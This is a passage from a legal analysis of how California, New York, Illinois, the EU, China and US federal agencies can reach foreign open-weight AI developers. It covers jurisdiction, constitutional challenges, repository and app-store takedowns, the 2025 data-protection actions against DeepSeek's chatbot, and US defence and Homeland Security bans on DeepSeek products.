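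### Whether a public upload is a purposeful contact

California's best argument is that the Toronto company chose a distribution method that includes California when it could have excluded the state. Tencent and Meta have both written licences that exclude territories, and Meta has blocked downloads. A company that doesn't try to exclude California, sees its downloads rise and benefits from the resulting reputation has arguably accepted the state as part of its audience. *Briskin* supports this argument because the decision does not require any special interest in California. California also has the practical argument that, if a worldwide release creates no purposeful contact anywhere, the developers whose models reach the most people would have to answer in the fewest courts.

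The company would rely on *Walden* and on the differences between a file and Shopify's software. Shopify allegedly operated on Briskin's phone, knew where it was and kept taking data from it to make money. The Toronto company uploaded a file to a repository once, and the repository delivered it to a Californian who chose to download it. The English manufacturer in *Nicastro* had a distributor and wanted American buyers, and even that did not give New Jersey's courts jurisdiction. The company could add that the state's claim concerns a document missing from a Canadian website, which has little to do with any download.

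If the company only uploaded the model, it probably has the better argument. The Supreme Court has looked for conduct directed at the particular state, and an upload available to everyone is weak evidence of that. A launch event in San Francisco, paid support for Californian users or an agreement with a Californian cloud company to offer the model would each give the court better evidence of such conduct and weaken the company's argument.

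New York has a slightly stronger claim to jurisdiction if the company uses Hugging Face, which is headquartered there, because the company must accept the platform's terms to open an account. But in *Burger King v. Rudzewicz* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a contract with a resident of a state does not by itself give that state's courts jurisdiction over the other party. Free hosting terms that nobody negotiated seem a particularly weak basis for jurisdiction.

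### Regulating conduct outside the state

If a court can hear the case, the developer may argue that the state has no power to regulate it. The Constitution gives Congress authority over commerce between the states and with foreign countries. Courts have read this grant of authority as also limiting state laws, even where Congress has not acted. This limit is known as the dormant Commerce Clause.

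*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) weakened this argument, which developers could once have made with some confidence. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small enclosures. Almost all pork eaten in California comes from other states, so in practice the ban changed how farmers elsewhere kept their animals. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the producers' challenge and rejected the idea that a law is almost automatically invalid because it has large effects in other states. It explained that the doctrine mainly prohibits state laws that discriminate against outsiders.

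The pork law, however, applied to sales in California, while SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained a large enough model. The Court in *Ross* distinguished earlier decisions about laws that directly regulated transactions wholly outside the state. A developer that offers nothing to Californians could rely on that distinction, and a court could accept it without striking down the law for everyone else. MultiState suggests that New York's scope clause may protect the RAISE Act from this kind of challenge. It probably does for models that a developer offers in New York, but that argument is weaker when the only link to the state is a copy that someone else chose to run there.

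New York's law is also open to challenge because it exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities "in New York state", but not at those elsewhere. A university in Toronto or Boston that trained a frontier model could complain of the discrimination that *Ross* identified as the main concern. This is unlikely to invalidate the Act, since few universities can afford to train such a model and a court might extend the exemption to those outside the state.

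Courts can also weigh a law's burden on commerce against its local benefits. The three laws set different deadlines for reporting incidents, and only Illinois requires an audit. But a developer can satisfy all three by following the strictest rule on each point, so the burden is mostly paperwork. Foreign developers can also cite *Japan Line v. County of Los Angeles* (1979), which concerned a local tax on Japanese shipping containers. In that case, the Supreme Court reviewed more strictly state measures that interfere with a uniform national policy on foreign trade. This argument is difficult to make while there is no such policy on frontier AI.

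### Publishing code as speech

A developer might also claim that publishing weights is speech protected by the First Amendment. The usual precedent is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999). Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption program, and the government required him to get an export licence before posting the source code online. A Ninth Circuit panel held that source code can be expression, because programmers use it to communicate ideas, and that the licensing scheme unlawfully restrained it. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so *Bernstein* is not binding.

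Weights are a harder case than source code because nobody can learn how a model works by reading billions of numbers, as a programmer can by reading an encryption program. But researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and a court might protect publication for that reason.

The three state laws let a developer publish whatever weights it likes but require it to publish other things as well, so the argument about publication is of little use against them. A developer would do better to argue that this requirement is compelled speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate content such as hate speech, because the reports would force the companies to take positions on controversial subjects. California would answer that a safety framework describes a company's own procedures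 for its own product, which is closer to ordinary safety disclosure. That answer is strong for testing methods and cybersecurity, but somewhat weaker for a company's opinion on whether its model could cause a catastrophe.

Many foreign developers cannot make either argument themselves. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020), the US government had funded foreign affiliates of American health charities and required them to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, even if they are closely linked to American ones. The Toronto company therefore could not object to California's framework on First Amendment grounds, but an American subsidiary could.

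American users have their own First Amendment rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected the right of people in the United States to receive communist publications from abroad without first having to request them from the post office. A researcher in Chicago could make a similar claim if Illinois tried to stop her from downloading foreign model weights, but she has no such claim against a law that only requires the developer to file a report.

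This could change if New York amends its law. Governor Hochul is considering a requirement for kill switches, which would let someone isolate or shut down an advanced model that is out of control, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). A developer can't make a kill switch work reliably on downloaded copies, so a strict requirement would effectively ban publishing frontier weights and make the speech argument much more important.

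### Federal pre-emption in December 2026

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state law on AI. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. No federal statute seems to have done so by December 2026. In late November, New York was still preparing to apply its law. It had opened a registration portal, and its attorney general had announced an AI enforcement unit.

The Trump administration opposes such laws. On 11 December 2025, the president signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Mondaq. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the agencies have to persuade a court that some other federal law or the Constitution forbids the statute. Illinois enacted its law seven months later despite strong opposition from the administration (Levi, Ridgway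 and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Governor JB Pritzker said at the signing that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to, according to Capitol News Illinois.

Foreign policy could also displace a state law without a new federal statute. California once required insurers to disclose policies that they or their affiliates had sold in Europe around the time of the Holocaust. The Supreme Court struck the law down in *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) because it conflicted with the president's agreements with European governments on settling claims under such policies. A Chinese developer could cite the case if the United States made an agreement with China about what AI companies must disclose. A general federal preference for light regulation would be a much weaker basis for a challenge.

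A federal law that replaced the three sets of state rules might make foreign developers easier to sue, including those that want pre-emption to escape the state rules. For claims under federal law, a court can count a foreign defendant's contacts with the whole country if no single state could hear the case. In *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), the Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment, which governs federal claims, limits jurisdiction less strictly than the Fourteenth, which governs the states. Downloads in fifty states and a few American trade shows might then be enough for jurisdiction, although the Court did not decide how far Congress can extend it.

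### Registration and published frameworks

There is no public sign that a developer based outside the United States has registered in New York or published a framework to comply with SB 53. New York's registration portal opened in November, and the deadline is 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register. It also reports that New York may take action against companies that don't, though a spokesperson declined to explain how.

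Some foreign companies, such as South Korea's Naver, have published safety frameworks under voluntary commitments made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. These frameworks may cover much of what SB 53 requires, but they are not evidence that the companies accept California's authority.

The absence of registrations is also weak evidence that companies are defying the law. A company might be waiting for the deadline, or might never have trained a model above 10^26 operations. The transparency report doesn't have to give the training compute, so outsiders may be unsure whether a developer that publishes one was required to.

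More information should become available in 2027. The New York office that runs the registration scheme must publish a list of the large developers that have filed. It will also accept reports of suspected incidents from the public, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, so it can learn about developers that never contact it. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions in SB 53, considering, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that the law covers a company.

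## Model repositories, clouds and app stores as points of control

When a foreign developer ignores a regulator, a company within the regulator's jurisdiction may still be able to cut off access to the developer's model. Most people get a model through at least one intermediary, such as a repository, a cloud company or an app store, and many of these companies have offices in the countries that regulate AI. But EU law gives them very few duties over a model distributed without an application. In the best-known cases so far, authorities acted against DeepSeek's chatbot in 2025, but the model's weights stayed online.

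### From the upload to the user

The Toronto company's model from the earlier examples has 30 billion parameters. In the common format of two bytes per parameter, the weights take up about 60 gigabytes. The company uploads them to Hugging Face, where anyone can download them with a line or two of code. It may put its code on GitHub, which Microsoft owns, but GitHub blocks files over 100 megabytes in ordinary repositories, so developers usually keep the weights elsewhere. Chinese laboratories often upload to both Hugging Face and ModelScope, a similar repository run by Alibaba.

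Once a developer releases a model's weights, copies spread quickly. Some users re-upload the weights unchanged under their own accounts. Others publish fine-tuned versions, or quantised ones, which store each number less precisely and can shrink the file to a quarter of its size. Cloud companies load the weights onto their own servers and sell access. App developers build products on the weights or on a cloud company's API, and Apple and Google distribute many of those apps.

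| Step | Who controls it | Can an EU authority reach them? | Effect of cutting it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original page | Hugging Face, GitHub, ModelScope | Hugging Face has a Paris office and GitHub belongs to Microsoft; ModelScope is harder | Ends downloads from that page |
| Re-uploads and mirrors | Individual users, small sites, file-sharing networks | Sometimes | Small while other copies remain |
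| Hosted access | Amazon, Microsoft and many smaller companies | Usually, for the large ones | Ends use through that company |
| Finished app | The app's developer | Only if it has a local presence | Ends one product |
| App store | Apple and Google, both through Irish companies | Yes | Ends new installations, but not use of a website |
| Private copy | The user | In principle | Hardly practical |

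A model's size affects which point of control matters most. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up roughly 670 gigabytes in their original 8-bit format, more than the combined memory of eight 80-gigabyte Nvidia H100 chips. Few people own hardware with that much memory, so most users of the full model depend on someone else's servers. The Toronto model takes up about 15 gigabytes when quantised and can run on a good gaming computer. Pressure on cloud companies would therefore affect most users of the full DeepSeek-V3 but might miss many users of the Toronto model.

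### The duties of intermediaries

The AI Act gives importers and distributors duties, but only for high-risk AI systems. Under Article 23, an importer must check that the foreign provider has completed the required assessment, written the technical documentation and appointed a representative. Under Article 24, a distributor must check, among other things, that the system carries the CE marking and comes with instructions. Both must hold back a system if they have reason to think it breaks the rules. The Act defines both roles only for AI systems, so nobody can be the importer or distributor of a model on its own. A French company that mirrors the Toronto company's weights therefore doesn't have to check whether that company has published a training summary.

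Authorities also have stronger powers over systems than over models. Under Article 14 of the 2019 market surveillance regulation, an authority can require the removal of online content about a product that poses a serious risk, if nothing else would work. If the site refuses, the authority can have access to the site restricted. The AI Act applies that regulation to AI systems. The Act also lets the Commission request that a provider withdraw a general-purpose model, but gives the Commission no clearly equivalent power over a repository.

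A repository has duties under the Digital Services Act. The text published by the Council of the EU covers foreign intermediaries with a "substantial connection" to the Union, which can come from having an establishment there, targeting a member state, or having many users relative to the population. A large user base is easier to prove than an intention to target Europeans, so a popular repository can hardly argue that it falls outside the Act.

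Article 6 protects a host from liability for files its users store. The host loses this protection if it knows a file is illegal and doesn't promptly remove it or disable access. Article 8 bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor uploads. Under Article 16, a host must let anyone submit a notice that gives the location of specific content and explains why it is illegal. The host must then decide diligently and without bias, but it may leave the content up. A notice gives the host knowledge of illegality only if a careful host could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination".

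An order under Article 9 of the EU's Digital Services Act has more force than a notice, but Article 9 doesn't itself give authorities the power to issue such orders. An authority must name a legal basis in other EU or national law, give reasons and identify the content. It must also limit the order's territorial scope to what is strictly necessary. For a model that broke only EU rules, this would probably mean blocking European visitors and leaving the file available to everyone else.

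A cloud company that chooses a model, runs it on its own servers and sells access probably can't claim the liability protection for hosts, because it isn't storing a file at the developer's request. But losing that protection matters only if some other law makes the company liable. Under the AI Act, the developer keeps the duties for the model as long as it counts as the provider. The cloud company would take on its own duties if it added a chat interface and sold the result as an AI system.

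In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects hosts from most state-law claims that treat them as the publisher of other people's uploads. California, New York or Illinois would therefore struggle to enforce its frontier law by suing a repository.

### Whether an undocumented model is illegal content

The Digital Services Act defines illegal content as information that, "in itself or in relation to an activity", breaks EU law or a compatible national law. Recital 12 supports a broad reading of this definition and mentions the sale of non-compliant products. A file of model weights is information, and uploading it may place the model on the EU market. If the developer has not prepared a document that the AI Act requires, the file arguably relates to an unlawful activity.

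Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers to produce documents but doesn't expressly forbid them to release a model without them. Publishing the training summary would not have changed the Toronto company's weights. Article 54 is closer to a condition of market entry, because it requires the provider to appoint a representative before placing the model on the market. A model released without a required representative therefore more plausibly counts as illegal content than one that only lacks a summary.

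Verfassungsblog (2024), a legal commentary website, published criticism that the definition is vague and doesn't settle which member state's law decides whether content is illegal. The second criticism matters less here because the AI Act's duties for model providers are the same throughout the EU.

Even if the definition covers undocumented models, a notice about one would rarely give the host the necessary knowledge. Hugging Face would have to work out whether the model is general-purpose, whether the upload placed it on the EU market, whether the licence qualifies as open-source, and whether the provider has until August 2027 to comply. Lawyers disagree about when an upload places a model on the EU market, and Hugging Face may need training records it has never seen to tell whether the model is general-purpose. A notice would be much stronger if it came with a Commission decision that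 the provider had broken the Act, because the host could then rely on the Commission's legal analysis.

### The action against DeepSeek's chatbot in 2025

DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence. It also offered a free chatbot, which sent users' prompts to its servers. Data protection authorities objected to the chatbot, and the company's response varied considerably by country.

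In a complaint to the Italian data protection authority, the consumer group Euroconsumers (2025) argued that the authority could act on its own because DeepSeek had no establishment in the EU. Under the GDPR, a company with its main establishment in Ireland deals mostly with the Irish regulator, but a company with no establishment in the EU cannot rely on that rule. DeepSeek could therefore face separate action by every national authority.

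The Italian authority asked DeepSeek for information on 28 January. Two days later, the two companies behind the chatbot replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them, according to Garante privacy's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025). The authority considered the reply entirely inadequate, ordered them the same day to stop processing Italian users' data, and opened an investigation. By then the app was no longer in the Italian app stores, but people in Italy were still using the website, which was enough for the GDPR to apply, as datenschutz notizen's *Italian Data Protection Authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market* explains. D'Ottavio, in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*, describes the order as definitive, which suggests that it has no expiry date, but the companies were in China and denied that the authority had any power over them.

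DeepSeek was more cooperative in South Korea. It suspended new downloads of its app on 15 February 2025 and acknowledged that it had not fully considered Korean privacy law, according to The Korea Times' *China's AI model downloads temporarily blocked in South Korea over privacy concerns* (2025). The newspaper describes the suspension as voluntary, although the Personal Information Protection Commission was already investigating. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open.

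On 24 April, the Korean commission published its finding that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek argued that it needed the transfers for security and to improve the service, but the commission saw no need to send entire prompts. Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) reports that the company had stopped the transfers on 10 April.

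Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reports that if DeepSeek accepted the commission's recommendations within ten days, they would become equivalent to an official correction order, and the company would have 60 days to report on its progress. DeepSeek accepted some of them. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*, on 28 April it revised its privacy policy, added a Korean version and resumed downloads. The suspension had lasted a little over ten weeks and had changed how the company handled Korean users' data.

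In Germany, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) based her case against DeepSeek's app on transfers of personal data to China. She considered the GDPR applicable because the app had a German description in the stores and worked in German. On 6 May 2025 she asked DeepSeek to withdraw the app from German stores, stop the transfers or make them lawful. DeepSeek did none of these, and on 27 June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act.

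The notices seem to have achieved very little. Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back* reports that by August the app was still available, Google had said it did not intend to remove it, and Apple had not answered. In the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, the title of the chapter on the case still includes the words "requested blocking". AI CERTs, a training company and not a very strong source on this, found the app listed in Germany in March 2026.

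The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* summarises Theodore Christakis's argument that the Berlin notices are a misuse of Article 16. He points out that, under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, a foreign company that collects data directly from users isn't making a "transfer", so the alleged breach may not exist. He also objects that a non-binding notice leaves Apple and Google to judge a complicated privacy dispute. He would have regulators normally use the GDPR's own tools, and use a binding order under Article 9 only against uncooperative companies with no EU base.

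His first objection also helps explain why Google could refuse so easily. If specialists disagree about whether DeepSeek made a transfer, Google could not recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination, so the notice probably didn't remove its protection. The Article 9 order he proposes needs a legal basis in another law. The GDPR's corrective powers may not provide one, because they apply to whoever controls or processes the personal data, and an app store could deny doing either with people's DeepSeek chats.

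The Korean authority may have succeeded partly because DeepSeek could fairly easily do what the authority asked, which was to stop sending prompts to Volcano Engine and rewrite a privacy policy. The Berlin commissioner objected that Chinese authorities have extensive access to data held by Chinese companies, and DeepSeek can't change that access. To satisfy the commissioner, it would probably have needed to keep German users' data out of China.

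None of the three authorities acted against the weights. Their complaints concerned prompts and personal details sent to DeepSeek's servers. The open weights helped address concerns about data going to China, because people could run R1 on their own computers, and companies could use it through a cloud provider, without giving DeepSeek their data. On 30 January, the day of the Italian order, Amazon announced that it was offering R1 on its cloud.

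Data protection law might apply to some models' weights. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, since people can sometimes extract that data from it. The Board also expected companies that deploy a model to check, to an appropriate degree, whether its developer had used personal data unlawfully. An authority could therefore question a local company about a foreign model it runs, even if the developer never replies.

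### Blocking access at the border

China's 2023 rules on generative AI provide for technical blocking. Under Article 20, if a service offered from abroad to people in China breaks Chinese law or the rules themselves, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, notifies the relevant bodies, which take "technical measures and other necessary measures". This suits a country with close control over its network operators, because they can block a foreign chatbot without its developer's help.

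Article 20 applies less clearly to a developer that only publishes weights. According to Mondaq, the Chinese rules cover only those who provide AI services within China. A download page doesn't generate anything for the public, so it is doubtful whether publishing weights counts as a generative AI service.

Hugging Face has been largely inaccessible from mainland China since 2023. The company acknowledged the problem to the news site Semafor that October. Users had reported difficulties since about May, before China's generative AI rules took effect in August, so Article 20 of those rules is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Chinese users turned to ModelScope, virtual private networks and unofficial mirrors.

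The block did not keep foreign weights out of China. When DeepSeek released R1, it also published smaller models made by training Meta's Llama models on R1's output, so it had evidently obtained the Llama weights. Chinese laboratories still publish their own models on Hugging Face, so the block restricts ordinary users in China more than the companies the government might want to control.

An EU authority would find a similar block harder to justify. The Digital Services Act allows temporary restrictions on access for an intermediary's serious and persistent breaches of that Act, but not for a developer's breaches of the AI Act. Under its recitals, such an order is a last resort and should not unduly restrict access to lawful information. Blocking all of Hugging Face because of one undocumented model would almost certainly fail that test.

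Copyright owners might in some cases get a model's weights blocked more easily than the AI Office could. In *UPC Telekabel Wien* (2014), the Court of Justice accepted that a court can order an internet provider to block a website that makes films available without permission. If a European court decided that a model's weights contained unlawful copies of a publisher's books, the publisher could seek an order against the host or internet providers.

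### How many people use Chinese open-weight models

By mid-2026, Alibaba's Qwen models had passed one billion downloads and were the base for about 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face, according to National Law Review. Chinese models also processed about 61 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. OpenRouter's study with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, published in December 2025, found that Chinese open-weight models averaged about 13 per cent of weekly tokens over the previous year. The two figures don't cover exactly the same models, but the growth is probably real.

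Downloads are a poor measure of users. Hugging Face counts requests for particular files in a model's repository, so a company whose software fetches the same model every night adds a download each time. But someone who copies the weights from a colleague, or gets them from ModelScope, adds nothing to the Hugging Face count. OpenRouter counts actual use, but mainly by developers who like to compare models and prices. A bank with a fixed Microsoft contract, or an engineer running Qwen on her own machine, wouldn't appear in its figures.

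The figure for derivatives matters most for enforcement. Even if Alibaba's original pages were removed, a large share of recent models on Hugging Face would still contain Qwen weights that other people had modified and uploaded. A regulator who objected to the original would have to decide whether to pursue these models too, many of which belong to users in its own jurisdiction with legitimate projects.

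### What removal from one repository achieves

In June 2022 a machine-learning YouTuber published GPT-4chan, a model trained on an offensive internet forum, and Hugging Face disabled its downloads within days. By then people had downloaded it more than a thousand times. Hugging Face could act quickly on its own page because it needed nobody's permission, but it could do nothing about the copies that remained available elsewhere.

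In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Within about a week someone had shared the weights through BitTorrent, which lets users download files from one another without a central host. Meta sent takedown requests to GitHub and Hugging Face, but the weights kept circulating. A foreign regulator would presumably have no more success removing a model that its developer wanted to distribute.

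A host such as Hugging Face can find exact copies of a model fairly easily by comparing hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. But changing even one parameter changes the hash, and quantisation changes nearly all the parameters. To find modified versions, the host would have to compare the parameters themselves or rely on what uploaders write about where their models came from.

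Removal still makes a model less convenient to use. Many programs fetch weights automatically from a particular Hugging Face page and fail if the page is gone. A company's lawyers may also forbid staff to use a copy from an anonymous account, since someone could have tampered with it. If the Toronto company lost its page, hobbyists would quickly find a copy, while a hospital or insurer might switch to another model. Removal is therefore most effective against cautious organisations, which usually aren't the users regulators worry about most.

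It also matters when a repository acts. If Hugging Face withheld a model until its developer supplied the missing documents, there might be no copies to track down, unless the developer published it elsewhere.

### The case for making hosts check compliance

Legislators could require repositories to check a few things at upload. There are far fewer large repositories than developers, and the main ones have legal departments and known addresses. Hugging Face's *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act* (2024) warns developers outside the EU that the Act may cover them, and recommends the site's model cards and licence tools for preparing to comply. The guide lists duties for developers but none for the platform.

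The Digital Services Act contains a precedent in its rules for online marketplaces. Under Article 30, a marketplace must collect a trader's name, address and other details before letting it sell to consumers, and must make reasonable efforts to check them. Under Article 31, it must also randomly check whether official databases list products on sale as illegal. A repository of free weights probably isn't a marketplace under the Act, but similar rules could apply to it. Under such rules, the developer would supply a link to its training summary and the name of its representative, or explain why it doesn't need one. If the AI Office published a list of models it had found in breach, hosts could check uploads against that list without making legal judgements themselves.

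Such a duty need not cover all of the more than two million models on Hugging Face. Few models with under one billion parameters reach the Commission's threshold for general-purpose models, so hosts could ignore nearly all files below about two gigabytes in the common 16-bit format. They could also ignore most fine-tuned versions, since few people who modify a model use enough computation to count as the modified model's provider. A host can check file sizes and download counts itself, but would have to rely on the developer to report the training compute.

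The main objection is that hosts can check whether a document exists but not whether it is true. Hugging Face could confirm that the Toronto company's training summary includes a list of websites, but not that the list is complete. If it faced fines for mistakes, it would have good reason to reject doubtful uploads, which would probably hurt a student with an unusual model more than a large laboratory with lawyers. Requiring hosts to inspect the contents of every upload might also conflict with the ban on general monitoring, though requiring them to collect a few details from uploaders would be less likely to.

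Stricter checks could also drive developers to hosts that cooperate less with European authorities. For example, a Hangzhou laboratory could publish only on ModelScope, and Europeans could still download its models there. The AI Office would then lose a host that responds to its inquiries, and users would no longer have the protection of Hugging Face's malware scans. US proposals to restrict companies that host Chinese models would carry the same risk.

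Requiring repositories to label models that have missing documents seems a better first step than requiring them to remove those models. A label would help the hospital's lawyers, who want to know whether a model has a training summary, and would take a compliant developer only a few minutes. A developer that wanted to avoid the label could publish its weights without a repository. Mistral, a French company, released its first model this way in September 2023 by posting a BitTorrent link on social media.

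## Bans on buying or using foreign models

A government can forbid people under its control to buy or use a foreign developer's model instead of regulating the developer. It then doesn't need the developer's cooperation or proof that the developer placed anything on its market. The United States has done this to DeepSeek, first in a statute for the military and then in an order for the civilian government. As of December 2026, no federal rule seems to stop other Americans from running a Chinese model, though the Trump administration has reportedly considered several such rules.

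### The defence act's ban on DeepSeek

Congress put its ban in the annual defence authorisation act, which President Trump signed in December 2025. Section 1532, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to order the removal of "covered artificial intelligence" from the department's systems and devices. The term covers any AI that DeepSeek developed, including successors. It also covers AI from High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, from anyone High-Flyer owns, funds or supports, and from companies in which it owns at least a 20 per cent stake.

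Contractors may not use this AI in performing a defence contract. The Secretary can waive the ban case by case, for example for research, security testing or a mission-critical function. Section 6604 of the same act requires the intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems, according to Legis1.

Section 1532 applies based on who developed the model, so it covers a copy of DeepSeek's weights even if that copy never connects to China. Many other restrictions are narrower. In February 2025, New York banned DeepSeek's app from state devices and networks, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). The same month, South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked access to DeepSeek on government computers, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal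 civilian agencies* (2026). An official who ran downloaded DeepSeek weights in other software might not violate either measure.

The defence act treats other Chinese models more leniently. It requires the Secretary only to consider issuing guidance against AI from a wider class of companies, and only where the Secretary determines that the AI poses a national security risk. The class includes any AI company domiciled in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and any on certain US government lists. If the Secretary issues guidance, contractors must follow it too. The act's text does not itself extend the ban to this wider class, although Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026) and the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* both describe the ban as though it did. A defence contractor that uses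 Alibaba's Qwen is therefore not automatically in breach.

A contractor may still decide to avoid Qwen. Freshfields expects the government to make contractors certify compliance, and a false certificate could make them liable under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses. To avoid that risk, a company might exclude every Chinese model instead of researching who owns each developer.

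### The Homeland Security order

The order for civilian agencies rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Under the procedure described in Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG* (2025), an inter-agency council investigates a supplier and recommends action. The Secretary of Homeland Security then decides for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for defence systems and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence systems. The first published order, in September 2025, excluded the Swiss data protection company Acronis from intelligence systems. The Act can also apply to American companies. According to Mayer Brown (2026), in early 2026 the Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, notified Anthropic of a designation under the Act.

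Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 against DeepSeek on 24 July 2026, effective that day. The notice became available for public inspection on 19 October and appeared in the Federal Register the next day. *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (law firm Wiley, Legal 500, 2026) quotes the order's two main instructions. Agencies must exclude DeepSeek, its affiliates "and their products" from procurement, and must remove those products from their systems, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations".

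An American product that runs on DeepSeek's weights almost certainly falls under the removal instruction. The exclusion instruction doesn't mention third-party products, so on a literal reading an agency could buy the product but would then have to remove it, which gives agencies no good reason to buy it. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes parallel orders from the Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence, and reports that the civilian order is broader because it includes products developed using DeepSeek.

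Contractors must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they or their subcontractors supplied such products or used them on a government contract, and they have three business days to report any they find. The federal regulations (eCFR) do not require companies outside the government's supply chain to remove these products.

Agencies that want to keep a product can ask for an exception. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) gives the deadline as 60 days after the order was issued. That would have been 22 September, four weeks before the Federal Register notice was published in October. The agencies presumably received the order directly, but their contractors had no notice to consult until then.

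### Recognising a DeepSeek product

The phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations" can mean several things. CNews' *Власти США запретили сами себе ПО, созданное с помощью DeepSeek* (2026), a Russian report that draws on The Register, raises the question of whether the phrase covers only software that calls a DeepSeek model or also software containing code written by such a model. The table compares the most likely readings of the order and the defence act.

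| Product | Defence act | Homeland Security order |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own chatbot or API | Covered | Covered |
| An American product running DeepSeek's unmodified weights on American servers | Covered | Covered |
| A model that an American company fine-tuned from those weights | Arguable | Almost certainly covered |
| An American model trained partly on DeepSeek's answers | Probably not covered | Doubtful |
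| Ordinary software containing some code that DeepSeek wrote | Probably not covered, but a contractor may not use DeepSeek to write it for a defence contract | Doubtful |

A real example of the third row is R1 1776, which the American search company Perplexity published in February 2025. Perplexity had retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions the original avoided because of Chinese censorship. The defence act covers AI "developed by" DeepSeek, so Perplexity could argue that the act doesn't cover R1 1776 because Perplexity developed it. The Pentagon could reply that nearly everything in the model came from DeepSeek. The word "successor" in the act doesn't resolve the dispute, because it most naturally means a successor that DeepSeek itself developed.

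On its widest reading, the Homeland Security order would cover some well-known American models. Nvidia disclosed in 2025 that it had trained its Llama Nemotron models partly on answers from DeepSeek's R1. Those models contain none of DeepSeek's weights and send no data to China, so removing them would do little to serve the order's stated purposes.

An agency will often be unable to tell which model it has bought. If the seller runs the model on its own servers, the agency sees only the answers. Asking the model for its name is unreliable, because the seller can train it to give a different one. An agency that obtains the weights can compare them with DeepSeek's to identify a fine-tuned version, since fine-tuning usually leaves most parameters close to their original values. But the comparison would not reveal that a different model had been trained on DeepSeek's answers, because that model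 has its own parameters.

The agency depends on what its contractor reports. The standard contract clause defines a reasonable inquiry as a search for information the contractor already has, and it doesn't require an audit. If a subcontractor never mentioned DeepSeek, the contractor could search honestly and find nothing. Users of OpenRouter and similar services may also not know which model answered, according to CNews.

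### Powers over private companies

The Commerce Department could extend a ban to the whole country through its rules on information and communications technology supply chains. The rules let it prohibit or restrict transactions in technology from companies under the control or jurisdiction of a foreign adversary, such as China, if the transactions pose an unacceptable risk. A transaction can include acquiring, installing or using the technology, so the department could try to forbid a free download. In 2024, Commerce used the rules against Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company whose software federal agencies had been ordered to remove in 2017. Mondaq expected the first order under the 2018 Act to encourage Commerce to look at the same suppliers. There is no public sign that Commerce has used the rules against an AI model.

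The Kaspersky ban would be a poor template for open weights. The US Commerce Department stopped the company from selling software and updates to Americans but didn't penalise customers who kept using software they already had. Antivirus software soon becomes less useful without updates, but downloaded model weights lose little of their usefulness.

A ban on downloads might also exceed the department's powers. The supply-chain rules rest largely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which doesn't let the president restrict imports of "information or informational materials". Federal judges relied partly on this exception in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. American users could argue that the exception also covers model weights. The government would probably answer that weights are software, which people download to run rather than read. No court seems to have decided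 the question.

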